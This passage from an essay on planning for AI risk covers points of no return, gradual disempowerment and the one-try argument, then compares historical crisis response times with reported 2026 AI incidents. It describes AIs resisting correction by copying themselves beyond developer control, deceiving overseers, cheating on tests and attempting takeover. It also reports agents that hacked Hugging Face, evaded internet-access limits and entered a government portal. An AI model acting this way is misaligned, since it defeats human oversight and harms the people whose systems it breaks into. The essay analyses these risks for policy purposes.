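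Adaptive planning suits the hiring software for the same reasons it suits the Thames. A regulator can track how many applicants from each group the software rejects, order changes when the gap between groups exceeds an agreed limit, and make employers reconsider people they turned away. These measures still work if the regulator acts late, although they cost more.

Advance warning matters less for the attack on the ministry. If the outage costs £5 million a day, cutting the recovery from ten days to two saves £40 million, even if nobody saw the attack coming. It therefore makes sense to spend money on backups, rehearsals and staff who are allowed to disconnect systems without asking first.

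For slow, irreversible harm, a countermeasure has to take effect before the point of no return. In the lake example, that point came years after the threshold, so managers still had time to act after the lake crossed it. With AI, the point of no return may come before any serious harm. Suppose a signal appears 36 months before visible harm, the point of no return comes 24 months before that harm, and a government needs 18 months to react. The government has only 12 months after the signal, so it will react six months too late, even though the harm is not yet visible.

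Adaptive planning fails when harm is both sudden and irreversible, because the response comes too late to prevent the harm and nobody can repair it afterwards. Only measures already in place when the signal appears can help. Planners can also try to make the harm less sudden relative to their response by reacting faster, or make it reversible by securing a means of repair that survives it.

### Where the points of no return lie

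Extinction is the clearest case, because it leaves nobody to make repairs. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), calls a harm "terminal" if it destroys its victims or permanently cripples their prospects, and "endurable" if they can eventually recover. By this standard, even a Nazi-style world empire that lasted ten years would be endurable, though horrible. One of his terminal dangers is an engineered virus with high mortality and a long delay before symptoms. Its spread could pass the point of no return while everyone still seemed healthy. If infections doubled every three days and symptoms took three weeks to appear, one infection would become 128 before the first person fell ill.

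The release or theft of a model can't be undone once a copy of its weights reaches someone who won't delete it. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can't recall the copies or stop their holders from removing the safeguards. Bostrom saw the same problem in biology, where Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every infected mouse and soon published the work.

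People may also publish something before they know that it is dangerous. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and shares the plans online. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and by the time someone finds out that it can, the plans are already public.

An AI that can resist correction poses a different problem, because it can disable the means of repair. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to the loss of the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, NASA engineers sent the lander new battery software and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. It could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. An AI could cut off correction deliberately, for instance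 by running copies of itself on computers that its developers don't control. The point of no return comes when the AI can reliably do this, though it might keep cooperating for years afterwards.

A group that uses AI to entrench its power reaches the point of no return when it no longer needs anyone who might refuse to obey. Past rulers needed soldiers, police and officials, who could disobey or let a revolt succeed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that automated security forces would weaken this check, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they pressured the government. A government could install such a system legally and use it mainly against crime for years before anyone abused it. Such a regime could still lose power if foreign rivals defeated it or its leaders fell out with each other.

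### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues mainly examine a slower process in which people lose control without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

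In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. If AI did most of that work better and more cheaply, people would lose much of their income and bargaining power. Competition would push firms and governments to hand work over to AI, because those that insisted on human control would fall behind rivals that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people lose influence over the economy, though they may even get richer through shares or government payments. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. A planner who watched only growth and household income would see both improve throughout the relative stage.

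Attempts to repair one harm can create another. If a government taxes AI profits and shares out the money, people keep an income, but the government no longer needs their taxes and they depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Oil revenue does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though its government still taxes its citizens heavily.

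The point of no return comes when people have too little influence left in any of these systems to reform the others. The earlier formula for a controller of limited strength suggests why this could happen soon. Suppose the share of important decisions left to AI doubles every two years, and a society with people fully in charge could take back at most 20 percentage points a year. If that ability never weakened, society could reverse the trend until AI made about 58% of the decisions. But if the ability shrinks in proportion to the share of decisions that people still make, the limit falls to about 37%. AI would reach this lower limit about sixteen months before it reached 58%, while people still made most of the decisions. These figures are invented, but any process that weakens the people who could stop it will reach its point of no return sooner.

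Kulveit and colleagues suggest several signposts, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular culture that people still create. They admit that many of the systems these signposts track have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. Planners could therefore measure a trend without knowing what level should trigger action.

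The slow process may also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which many small disruptions weaken society until a single critical event causes a catastrophe. Planners who rely on the slow trend could run out of time without warning.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment or a serious accident could interrupt that progress by turning voters against AI while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion before then. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, and the answer could differ between countries. But a country that restricted AI would still face competition from those that didn't.

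### Why the point of no return may go unnoticed

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them not to.
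- Weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development.
- AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments won't take warnings seriously.

In none of these cases has an AI seized power or caused a visible disaster. Kokotajlo cites a similar remark by the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks. Ord advises people to focus on when they can still act, rather than on when the event happens. His example is climate change, whose effects come long after their causes.

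In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come before economic growth rises sharply, so growth may not give the warning of dangerous AI that some people expect. Both are effects of AI's abilities, but they need not follow at the same speed. Growth has to wait for wide adoption, whereas a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could influence a political faction much sooner.

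As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo observes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world economic growth picked up only around 1850. This is good evidence that growth can be a late signpost. But it doesn't show that a point of no return would be invisible, since the conquered peoples had plenty of other evidence that something was wrong. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy and says his arguments aren't conclusive. In a later review of the post, he still thought the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated.

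People may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, because recognising it requires knowing that every remaining action would fail. The lake model can show this for a lake, but there is no such model for a society. After METR's report on Anthropic, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. According to Zvi, another commentator asked whether people might already have lost control three months earlier. No measurement could have settled that question. An OpenAI employee added that some people use the phrase to mean extinction and others to mean something like gradual disempowerment.

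Political will makes the point of no return even harder to locate. A reader's comment on *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" version, in which people could technically switch AI off but governments no longer have the will to do it. The reader objects that this isn't really a point of no return, because governments can regain the will. That objection is fair if they regain it while people can still switch AI off.

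Planners can make the problem more manageable by tracking each means of correction separately. They can ask whether a company can still shut down every copy of its model, whether a court can enforce an order against the company, and whether the government still needs soldiers who can refuse orders. The answers won't show exactly when harm becomes irreversible, but they will show how many means of correction remain.

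### The argument that there is only one try

Adaptive planning is an organised form of trial and error, and several writers think trial and error fails for the worst AI risks. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can't handle existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. This follows from his definition of existential risk, because nobody can learn from a terminal disaster, but the definition doesn't show that an AI failure would be terminal.

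Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) try to show this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces a passage from the book's supporting material that divides AI development into "Before" and "After". Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist being aligned, which means being made to pursue what people intend. After, it could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to align it Before, and the alignment has to last under the conditions that come After. The argument depends on three premises:

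1. Developers will eventually build AI that could kill everyone or permanently prevent correction.
2. If that AI is badly aligned, it will succeed in doing one or the other.
3. Methods tested only on weaker AI will probably fail when AI becomes that powerful.

Delay or a ban could make the first premise false. The other two premises are harder to test. According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

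Most of Yudkowsky's examples in *Irretrievability* support the third premise. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, after an eleven-month flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a slow leak of fuel vapour that built up in weightlessness. Engineers understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but they couldn't fully reproduce the journey on Earth. Yudkowsky also points out that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they are safe with a billion, because an intelligent thief would return the ten.

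After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an AI behaves well because it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, more trials of the same kind don't show what it would do when it is stronger.

Trial and error can also fail without any jump in AI's power, and Wentworth describes several ways this can happen. Training may hide a fault instead of removing it. For example, an AI being trained to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that it only looked like a grasp. Feedback may also come too slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and no short laboratory test would have revealed how decades of exposure harmed people.

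There may be too little time to learn. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, which would force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

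Having only one try doesn't make failure likely, however. Yudkowsky cites the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940, as a plan that France couldn't revise after it failed. A commenter on his post points out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. The risk depends mostly on how well people understand the problem beforehand. Yudkowsky thinks people understand today's AI far less well than NASA understood space.

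Another reader there distinguishes having only one critical try from having limited time. If astronomers see an asteroid early enough, engineers can send one mission, watch the result and send another, so more warning allows more tries. But if the only defence is a shield close to Earth, engineers can use extra warning to improve it, but they can't see how well it works until the asteroid arrives. If aligning a superintelligent AI is like building the shield, even excellent signposts won't give developers a second try.

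### What the replies have to assume

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that people can still learn from failures that don't end in extinction, and might catch AIs attempting to take over. The researcher Sam Marks adds that AI may start deceiving people before it is good at it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and investigators could study what had happened. An AI might even attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected more powerful systems to replace it soon, though it would have a reason to wait if it expected its own chances to improve.

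This reply assumes that the smaller failures come first, that people notice them, and that these failures have the same causes as the fatal one. It also assumes that developers find and fix those causes in time. If developers only train the AI until the visible problem disappears, they may make the next failure harder to see.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects experiments on weaker systems to teach people a lot about alignment. Yudkowsky's defenders agree that people will learn something but question whether it will be enough. Neither side has measured how well lessons from weak systems carry over to much stronger ones. The gap between the weak systems and the stronger ones may also be large, because AI keeps advancing while researchers learn.

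Practice is most likely to help with faults that already appear in weak systems, such as cheating on tests. It helps least with faults that appear only when an AI has a realistic chance of overpowering people, since no safe experiment can offer it that chance. Developers could ask weaker AIs to help solve the problem, but they would have to trust advice they might not be able to check. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder. If one adviser says a powder will explode and another denies it, the lord can't easily find out who is right without mixing it himself.

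Wentworth thinks that relying on trial and error to align highly capable AI will almost certainly fail. A reader replied that each improvement makes success more likely, and that nobody knows how much improvement is enough. The reply is a good reason to doubt Wentworth's near-certainty, but it assumes that enough improvement is possible before a fatal failure.

Many harms that people call irreversible can be repaired, but with great difficulty. Nobody can recall a stolen model, but software companies can fix the flaws it exploits. A dictatorship can fall, and a government can force companies to put people back in charge of important decisions. These repairs are possible only if the people who would make them survive, still have the power to make them, and can work faster than the damage spreads.

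Repair can also come too late for some victims. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, but the bans didn't undo the harm to children who had already breathed the fumes. Bostrom makes a similar distinction when he calls genocide terminal for the people it destroys, even though humanity survives. A government that takes precautions only against human extinction would deal with such harms afterwards, when nobody can repair them for those who suffered most.

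## How fast institutions reacted in past crises

Repairs help only if institutions make them faster than the damage spreads, and past crises give planners a rough idea of how fast institutions might react. The table divides the reaction to each of six crises into detection, decision and implementation. Detection runs from an early warning to a sign that most decision-makers accepted, and it includes confirmation because historical records rarely separate the two.

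| Case | Detection | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 11 September 2001 | 17 minutes (first crash to second) | 39 minutes (order for all aircraft to land) | about 2½ hours (airspace clear) |
| US share trading, May 2010 | minutes (the "flash crash") | 5 weeks (new automatic halts) | about a day |
| US financial crisis | 13 months (August 2007 to September 2008) | 18 days (rescue law) | 25 days (first money for banks) |
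| COVID-19 in England | 73 days (31 December 2019 to 13 March 2020) | 10 days (lockdown announcement) | 3 days (legal force) |
| Ozone layer | almost 11 years (June 1974 to May 1985) | 28 months (Montreal Protocol) | 15 months (entry into force) |
| Asbestos in Britain | 32 years (1898 to 1930) | 69 years (full ban) | months |

In the financial crisis, the warning came when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage investments. Most decision-makers accepted that they had a serious problem when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Reaching that point took between 75% and 90% of the reaction time in this crisis, the English epidemic and the ozone case.

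Choosing these dates takes some judgement, because it is easy to pick out the right warning afterwards. On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush received an intelligence briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". If we count from that briefing, detection took 36 days instead of 17 minutes. The table also leaves out the time a measure needs to take effect. For example, scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

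### COVID-19 in doubling times

On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Its emergency committee was split on 23 January over whether this was an international emergency, and the WHO declared one a week later. By then, China had locked down Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei. Italy began a national lockdown on 9 March, Britain on 23 March and India on 24 March.

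Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments restricted contact. Most early published estimates were five to seven days. Suppose a country's hospitals could cope with 64 times the current number of patients. They would reach that limit after six doublings, which take 36 days if cases double every six days but only 18 if they double every three.

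Because of the testing lag, measures took at least nine days to show up in the figures, and cases could grow eightfold in the meantime. A government that tried a mild measure that did nothing, waited to see the result, and then tried a stronger one could have 64 times as many cases before it knew whether the second measure worked. Pellis and colleagues describe this pattern of gradually tougher measures across Europe.

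On 12 March 2020, Britain had 590 reported cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large. If cases double every three days, 590 become about 600,000 in thirty days. The BBC reports that key scientific advisers admitted they had also underestimated how fast the virus spread and overestimated their ability to control it.

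Reluctance to go first also contributed to delay. In *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, Pym summarises the inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March, although the experts did not yet know how widely the virus was spreading. Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and thought it best to wait for the WHO. Similarly, the students in the smoky room stayed seated because others were calm.

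Britain locked down eleven days after it had those 590 cases. At the unrestricted rate, infections would have grown thirteenfold in that time. They probably grew less, because the government had advised people on 16 March to avoid contact, and many had already started doing so.

A vaccine took much longer. British regulators approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, eleven months after the first report. It was the first to be approved after completing large trials, and the previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years. But if infections doubled every three days, a single infection would grow to more than the world's population in 33 doublings, or about a hundred days. The vaccine could still save many people because governments had first slowed the virus with lockdowns, a crude remedy they could use at once.

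### What a week was worth

Hallett, the inquiry's chair, published *Module 2 Report*, her findings on the government's decisions, in November 2025. She called February 2020 "a lost month". She wrote that the evidence suggests England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July, a 48% reduction, if the lockdown had begun one week earlier.

Her figure matches a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They estimated that 48,600 people died in England's first wave, and that 25,600 would have died if the lockdown had come a week earlier and 132,800 if it had come a week later. Another week of delay would have added about 84,000 deaths, far more than the 23,000 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented, because an epidemic adds more cases each week as it grows.

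If infections had doubled every three days right up to the lockdown, starting it a week earlier would have cut them to about a fifth. In the model, deaths fall by only about half, probably partly because people had already reduced their contacts and the virus kept spreading in care homes during the lockdown. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found a larger effect. If all the measures had come a week earlier, it estimated, there would have been about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

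Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that two critics of the estimate, professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. The estimate does come from a model, whose 95% range runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved. Even the low end would be a very large loss of life from a seven-day delay. Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had brought forward its autumn measures as well.

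Hallett thinks that if the government had issued its advice of 16 March sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. None of Britain's four governments had planned how to impose or end a lockdown, so they had to work out this most drastic option during the emergency.

Faster measurement could have given institutions more time. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulated government that tightens and relaxes restrictions according to case numbers. When the government's figures were two days old instead of fourteen, there were 80% fewer cases in total, and restrictions were slightly lighter on average.

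But better information was not enough to ensure a fast response. By autumn 2020, Britain had more testing and better data, and scientists had predicted a second wave for months. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and it began a two-week lockdown on 23 October. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The 18-day delay in Wales came after the government had received the advice, so an earlier warning might only have made the delay longer.

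### Powers that already existed

The quickest government response in the table used existing authority. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration already controlled American airspace, so it needed no new law to order some 4,500 aircraft to land. Ben Sliney, the manager who gave the order, was on his first day in the job, and nobody had given such an order before. The order worked because controllers already knew how to land planes and pilots already followed their instructions.

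Even the landing order came too late to stop the attacks. Three of the four hijacked planes had already crashed, and the fourth crashed about twenty minutes later, after its passengers fought the hijackers. The order protected against further hijackings, but there were none. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, found that the military never had more than nine minutes' notice of any of the hijackings.

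In the 2008 financial crisis, US authorities acted faster when they could use an existing power than when they needed a new law. Lehman failed on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG under an emergency power from the 1930s. The Treasury wanted $700 billion for a wider rescue, which required approval from Congress. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Congress passed a revised version on 3 October, eighteen days after Lehman failed, which is very fast for a law of that size.

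Legislatures can pass new laws quickly after a shock, but those laws may stay in force for a long time. Congress authorised military force within a week of the 2001 attacks, and the authorisation was still in force more than twenty years later. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks. Relying on existing laws has drawbacks too. The British government used existing public health law for its lockdowns. Hallett says this allowed rapid action but also led to fragmented decisions, less scrutiny by Parliament and public confusion.

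Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the policy institute Chatham House, find that crises speed up existing channels of response but "rarely create them from scratch". The 2008 financial crisis mainly gave more power to existing bodies, including central banks, finance ministries and the G20. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments negotiated through the International Atomic Energy Agency and adopted two conventions, on early notification and on assistance, within five months. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO was already weak and could not enforce anything, so each country largely improvised its own response.

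People form new connections during a crisis. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted hospitals across England. Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the initial response together and shared information informally. By that evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a web address. These connections formed quickly partly because the people involved already had the skills and authority to act.

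WannaCry also shows that a known remedy helps little if people don't use it. Microsoft had released a fix in March, two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it. Some hospital trusts then shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Wilkinson and colleagues call the crisis avoidable. British ministers strengthened the national cyber response afterwards, but the attack led to little international governance because no institution had the necessary jurisdiction.

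### When people are too slow to decide

Some harms develop too fast for people to decide how to respond. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, futures contracts on the main American share index lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. According to the two American market regulators' joint report, prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling and briefly sold for a penny, but most shares were close to their earlier prices by three o'clock.

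No official could have confirmed the fall, chosen a response and ordered the pause in that time. The exchange's staff had made the decision earlier, when they wrote the rule. A separate rule, introduced after the 1987 crash, could halt the whole stock market, but only if prices fell at least 10%, and they never fell that far. Within five weeks of the fall, regulators approved automatic five-minute pauses for individual shares. They later lowered the market-wide trigger, and the new rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

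An automatic response can also add to the danger. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7%. The markets closed early twice in the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended the rule.

Stock exchanges can run such experiments because an unnecessary pause does little harm and they can cancel bad trades, as they did after the flash crash. The fastest response here protected against a harm that people could partly undo, so it is weaker evidence of how an automatic rule would perform where one mistake could be permanent.

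### Signs that people accept

On 11 September, the second crash convinced almost everyone at once that the first had not been an accident. The early signs of the financial crisis were easier to explain away. Between August 2007 and September 2008, officials rescued one troubled bank after another, including Northern Rock in Britain and Bear Stearns in New York, and each could look like a separate failure. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that such framing affects which responses people consider legitimate, because an isolated failure doesn't seem to require exceptional measures.

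In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued from calculations that CFCs, the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but there was no global limit. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. An American satellite had measured the loss too, but its software had flagged the low readings as possible errors.

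Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the British discovery of Antarctic ozone loss, before scientists had settled what caused it. Evidently, a warning sign can be convincing enough to prompt governments to act before the science is complete. Governments had also signed a framework treaty on ozone in March 1985, two months before the discovery, which helped because diplomats already had a forum for negotiating limits.

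When people dispute the facts, even an obvious disaster may not produce cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues note that during COVID-19, governments disagreed about the origin of the virus, the public distrusted experts, and countries competed for vaccines. Everyone could see the deaths, but people still disagreed about who should pay to end the crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action.

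### Remedies and the people who lose by them

The ozone treaty was comparatively cheap. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes. The first version of the treaty only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but it also provided for regular reviews, and in 1990 governments strengthened it to a full phase-out. This is close to adaptive planning, and it worked even though the first limits were too weak.

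*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency study of hazards that governments were slow to control, traces warnings about asbestos in Britain back to 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was harming workers. By 1930, government researchers had found lung disease in two thirds of the long-term workers at one factory. New rules on dust followed in 1931, but they covered only part of the industry, and Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

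Asbestos was cheap, useful and already in millions of buildings. The cancers it caused often took decades to appear, so recent workers looked healthy and companies could claim that newer controls had solved the problem. By the time these workers' deaths showed that the claim was wrong, another generation had breathed the dust. According to a Dutch estimate, there would have been about 34,000 fewer victims if asbestos had been banned in 1965 instead of 1993.

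Climate change is closer to asbestos than to ozone in this respect. Wilkinson and colleagues cite it as a global crisis that has produced only inadequate commitments, because countries and companies have conflicting interests and the remedies are expensive. A government can sometimes reduce this resistance by compensating those who lose money. Closing US airspace after the September 11 attacks cost airlines heavily, and Congress approved a $15 billion support package for them within eleven days.

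Wilkinson and colleagues' list of conditions overlaps with these. They think the response to the 2008 crisis succeeded because the harm hit all major economies, institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and a few bodies had enough authority to act. However, they studied only three crises in detail, and several of the conditions occurred together, so there is too little evidence to tell which ones mattered most. They also mainly asked when a crisis leads to lasting governance, and a government can react quickly without achieving that.

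### What famous crises leave out

Famous crises are a sample biased in several directions. If an institution acts early enough, there may be no crisis to study, so a list of disasters makes institutions look slower than they usually are.

The table also leaves out false alarms. In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base, and one died. President Gerald Ford announced a national vaccination programme within weeks, and doctors vaccinated more than 40 million people before the end of the year. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. This reaction was fast by the standards of the table, but a planner who studied only real disasters would miss cases like it and conclude that faster is always better.

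The table's most serious omission is crises that left nobody able to respond. Every case it includes allowed at least a partial recovery after a late response. Governments rescued the remaining banks, scientists developed vaccines, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. An AI harm that became irreversible early might not allow a late response, so these cases are weak evidence that muddling through would work again.

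Governments can also easily prepare for the wrong crisis. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not cover a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Similarly, a response rehearsed for one kind of AI attack could fail against another. Wilkinson and colleagues expect cooperation to be easiest if an AI crisis hurts all the major powers about equally and has a clear cause. If it hurt one of them much more than its rivals, or if governments disputed who was responsible, the response might look more like the one to COVID-19 than the one to the 2008 financial crisis.

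If AI keeps advancing at its recent pace, reacting as slowly as institutions did in past crises would be a problem in itself. In the financial crisis, almost 15 months passed between the first frozen funds and the first payments under the rescue law. A quantity that doubles every four months grows about thirteenfold in that time.

AI may also speed up the response to a crisis by helping officials analyse data, find and repair software flaws, or draft emergency rules. But implementation took only three of the 86 days in the English case, so speeding it up would have saved little time. To make a large difference, AI would have to shorten the time people need to accept a warning and agree on a response. It might do that by producing clearer evidence sooner, but it might also prolong the delay by giving each side better arguments for waiting.

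## How fast companies and governments have reacted to AI

When an AI company discovered in 2026 that its own systems had misbehaved, it generally stopped some of its work within days or weeks, while governments that wanted binding rules needed years. In the table, "frontier AI" means the most capable models at the time.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents begin attacking Hugging Face (11 July 2026) | OpenAI traces the attack to them (20 July) | 9 days |
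| OpenAI traces the attack (20 July) | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause (18 August) | 29 days |
| An OpenAI agent evades limits on its internet access (20 September) | OpenAI pauses most work on its strongest models (by 25 September) | 5 days at most |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal (18 June) | The Australian government learns of it (10 September) | 84 days |
| British officials warn the prime minister about AI (29 November) | He repeats the warning to Parliament (30 November) | 1 day |
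| The prime minister's warning (30 November) | The summit at which he hopes for an agreement (27 November 2027) | almost 12 months |
| New York's frontier AI bill (March 2025) | It takes effect (January 2027) | 22 months |
| California's first frontier AI bill (February 2024) | A later bill takes effect (January 2026) | 23 months |
| Illinois's bill on AI in employment (February 2023) | It takes effect (January 2026) | 34 months |
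| The European Commission proposes the AI Act (April 2021) | It can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (August 2026) | 63 months |
| The same proposal (April 2021) | The first duties for high-risk uses apply (December 2027) | 79 months |

OpenAI announced a pause 38 days after the start of the July attack. If a danger doubles every four months, a company that fast could wait until the danger was at about 80% of the threshold before starting to respond. A legislature that needs 22 months would have to start at about 1/45 of the threshold, and one that needs 63 months at about 1/55,000, when the danger would probably be too small to measure.

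### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

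OpenAI could act on the agents as soon as it identified them, but it took longer to decide what to do about training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause may have begun before the announcement, so the delay was at most 29 days. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra six days later.

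On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had also paused other training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

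How fast the September pause seems depends on the starting date. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links the pause to a series of security failures, including unauthorised access to government websites and a leak of users' images. Counted from the entry into the Medicare portal on 18 June, the pause came after 99 days rather than five.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt it competitively. Two months later, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno. Outsiders therefore know roughly how fast OpenAI paused, but not how long the pause lasted or what OpenAI had to fix before restarting.

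### Victims who learned late

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the intrusion after 84 days, which includes the time OpenAI took to discover it and the time it took to report it. Better monitoring would speed up discovery, and a legal duty to report would speed up reporting. Until the victim knows about an intrusion, it can't check what the intruder saw or close the security gap. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in 84 days.

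Anthropic also took much longer to tell the public about an incident than to react after discovering it. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. By the end of August, it had halted some hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

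### A delay without an incident

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic, the company he runs, had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Anthropic delayed it because it wanted better protection against theft and more confidence in the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this delay with OpenAI's September pause, since Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's.

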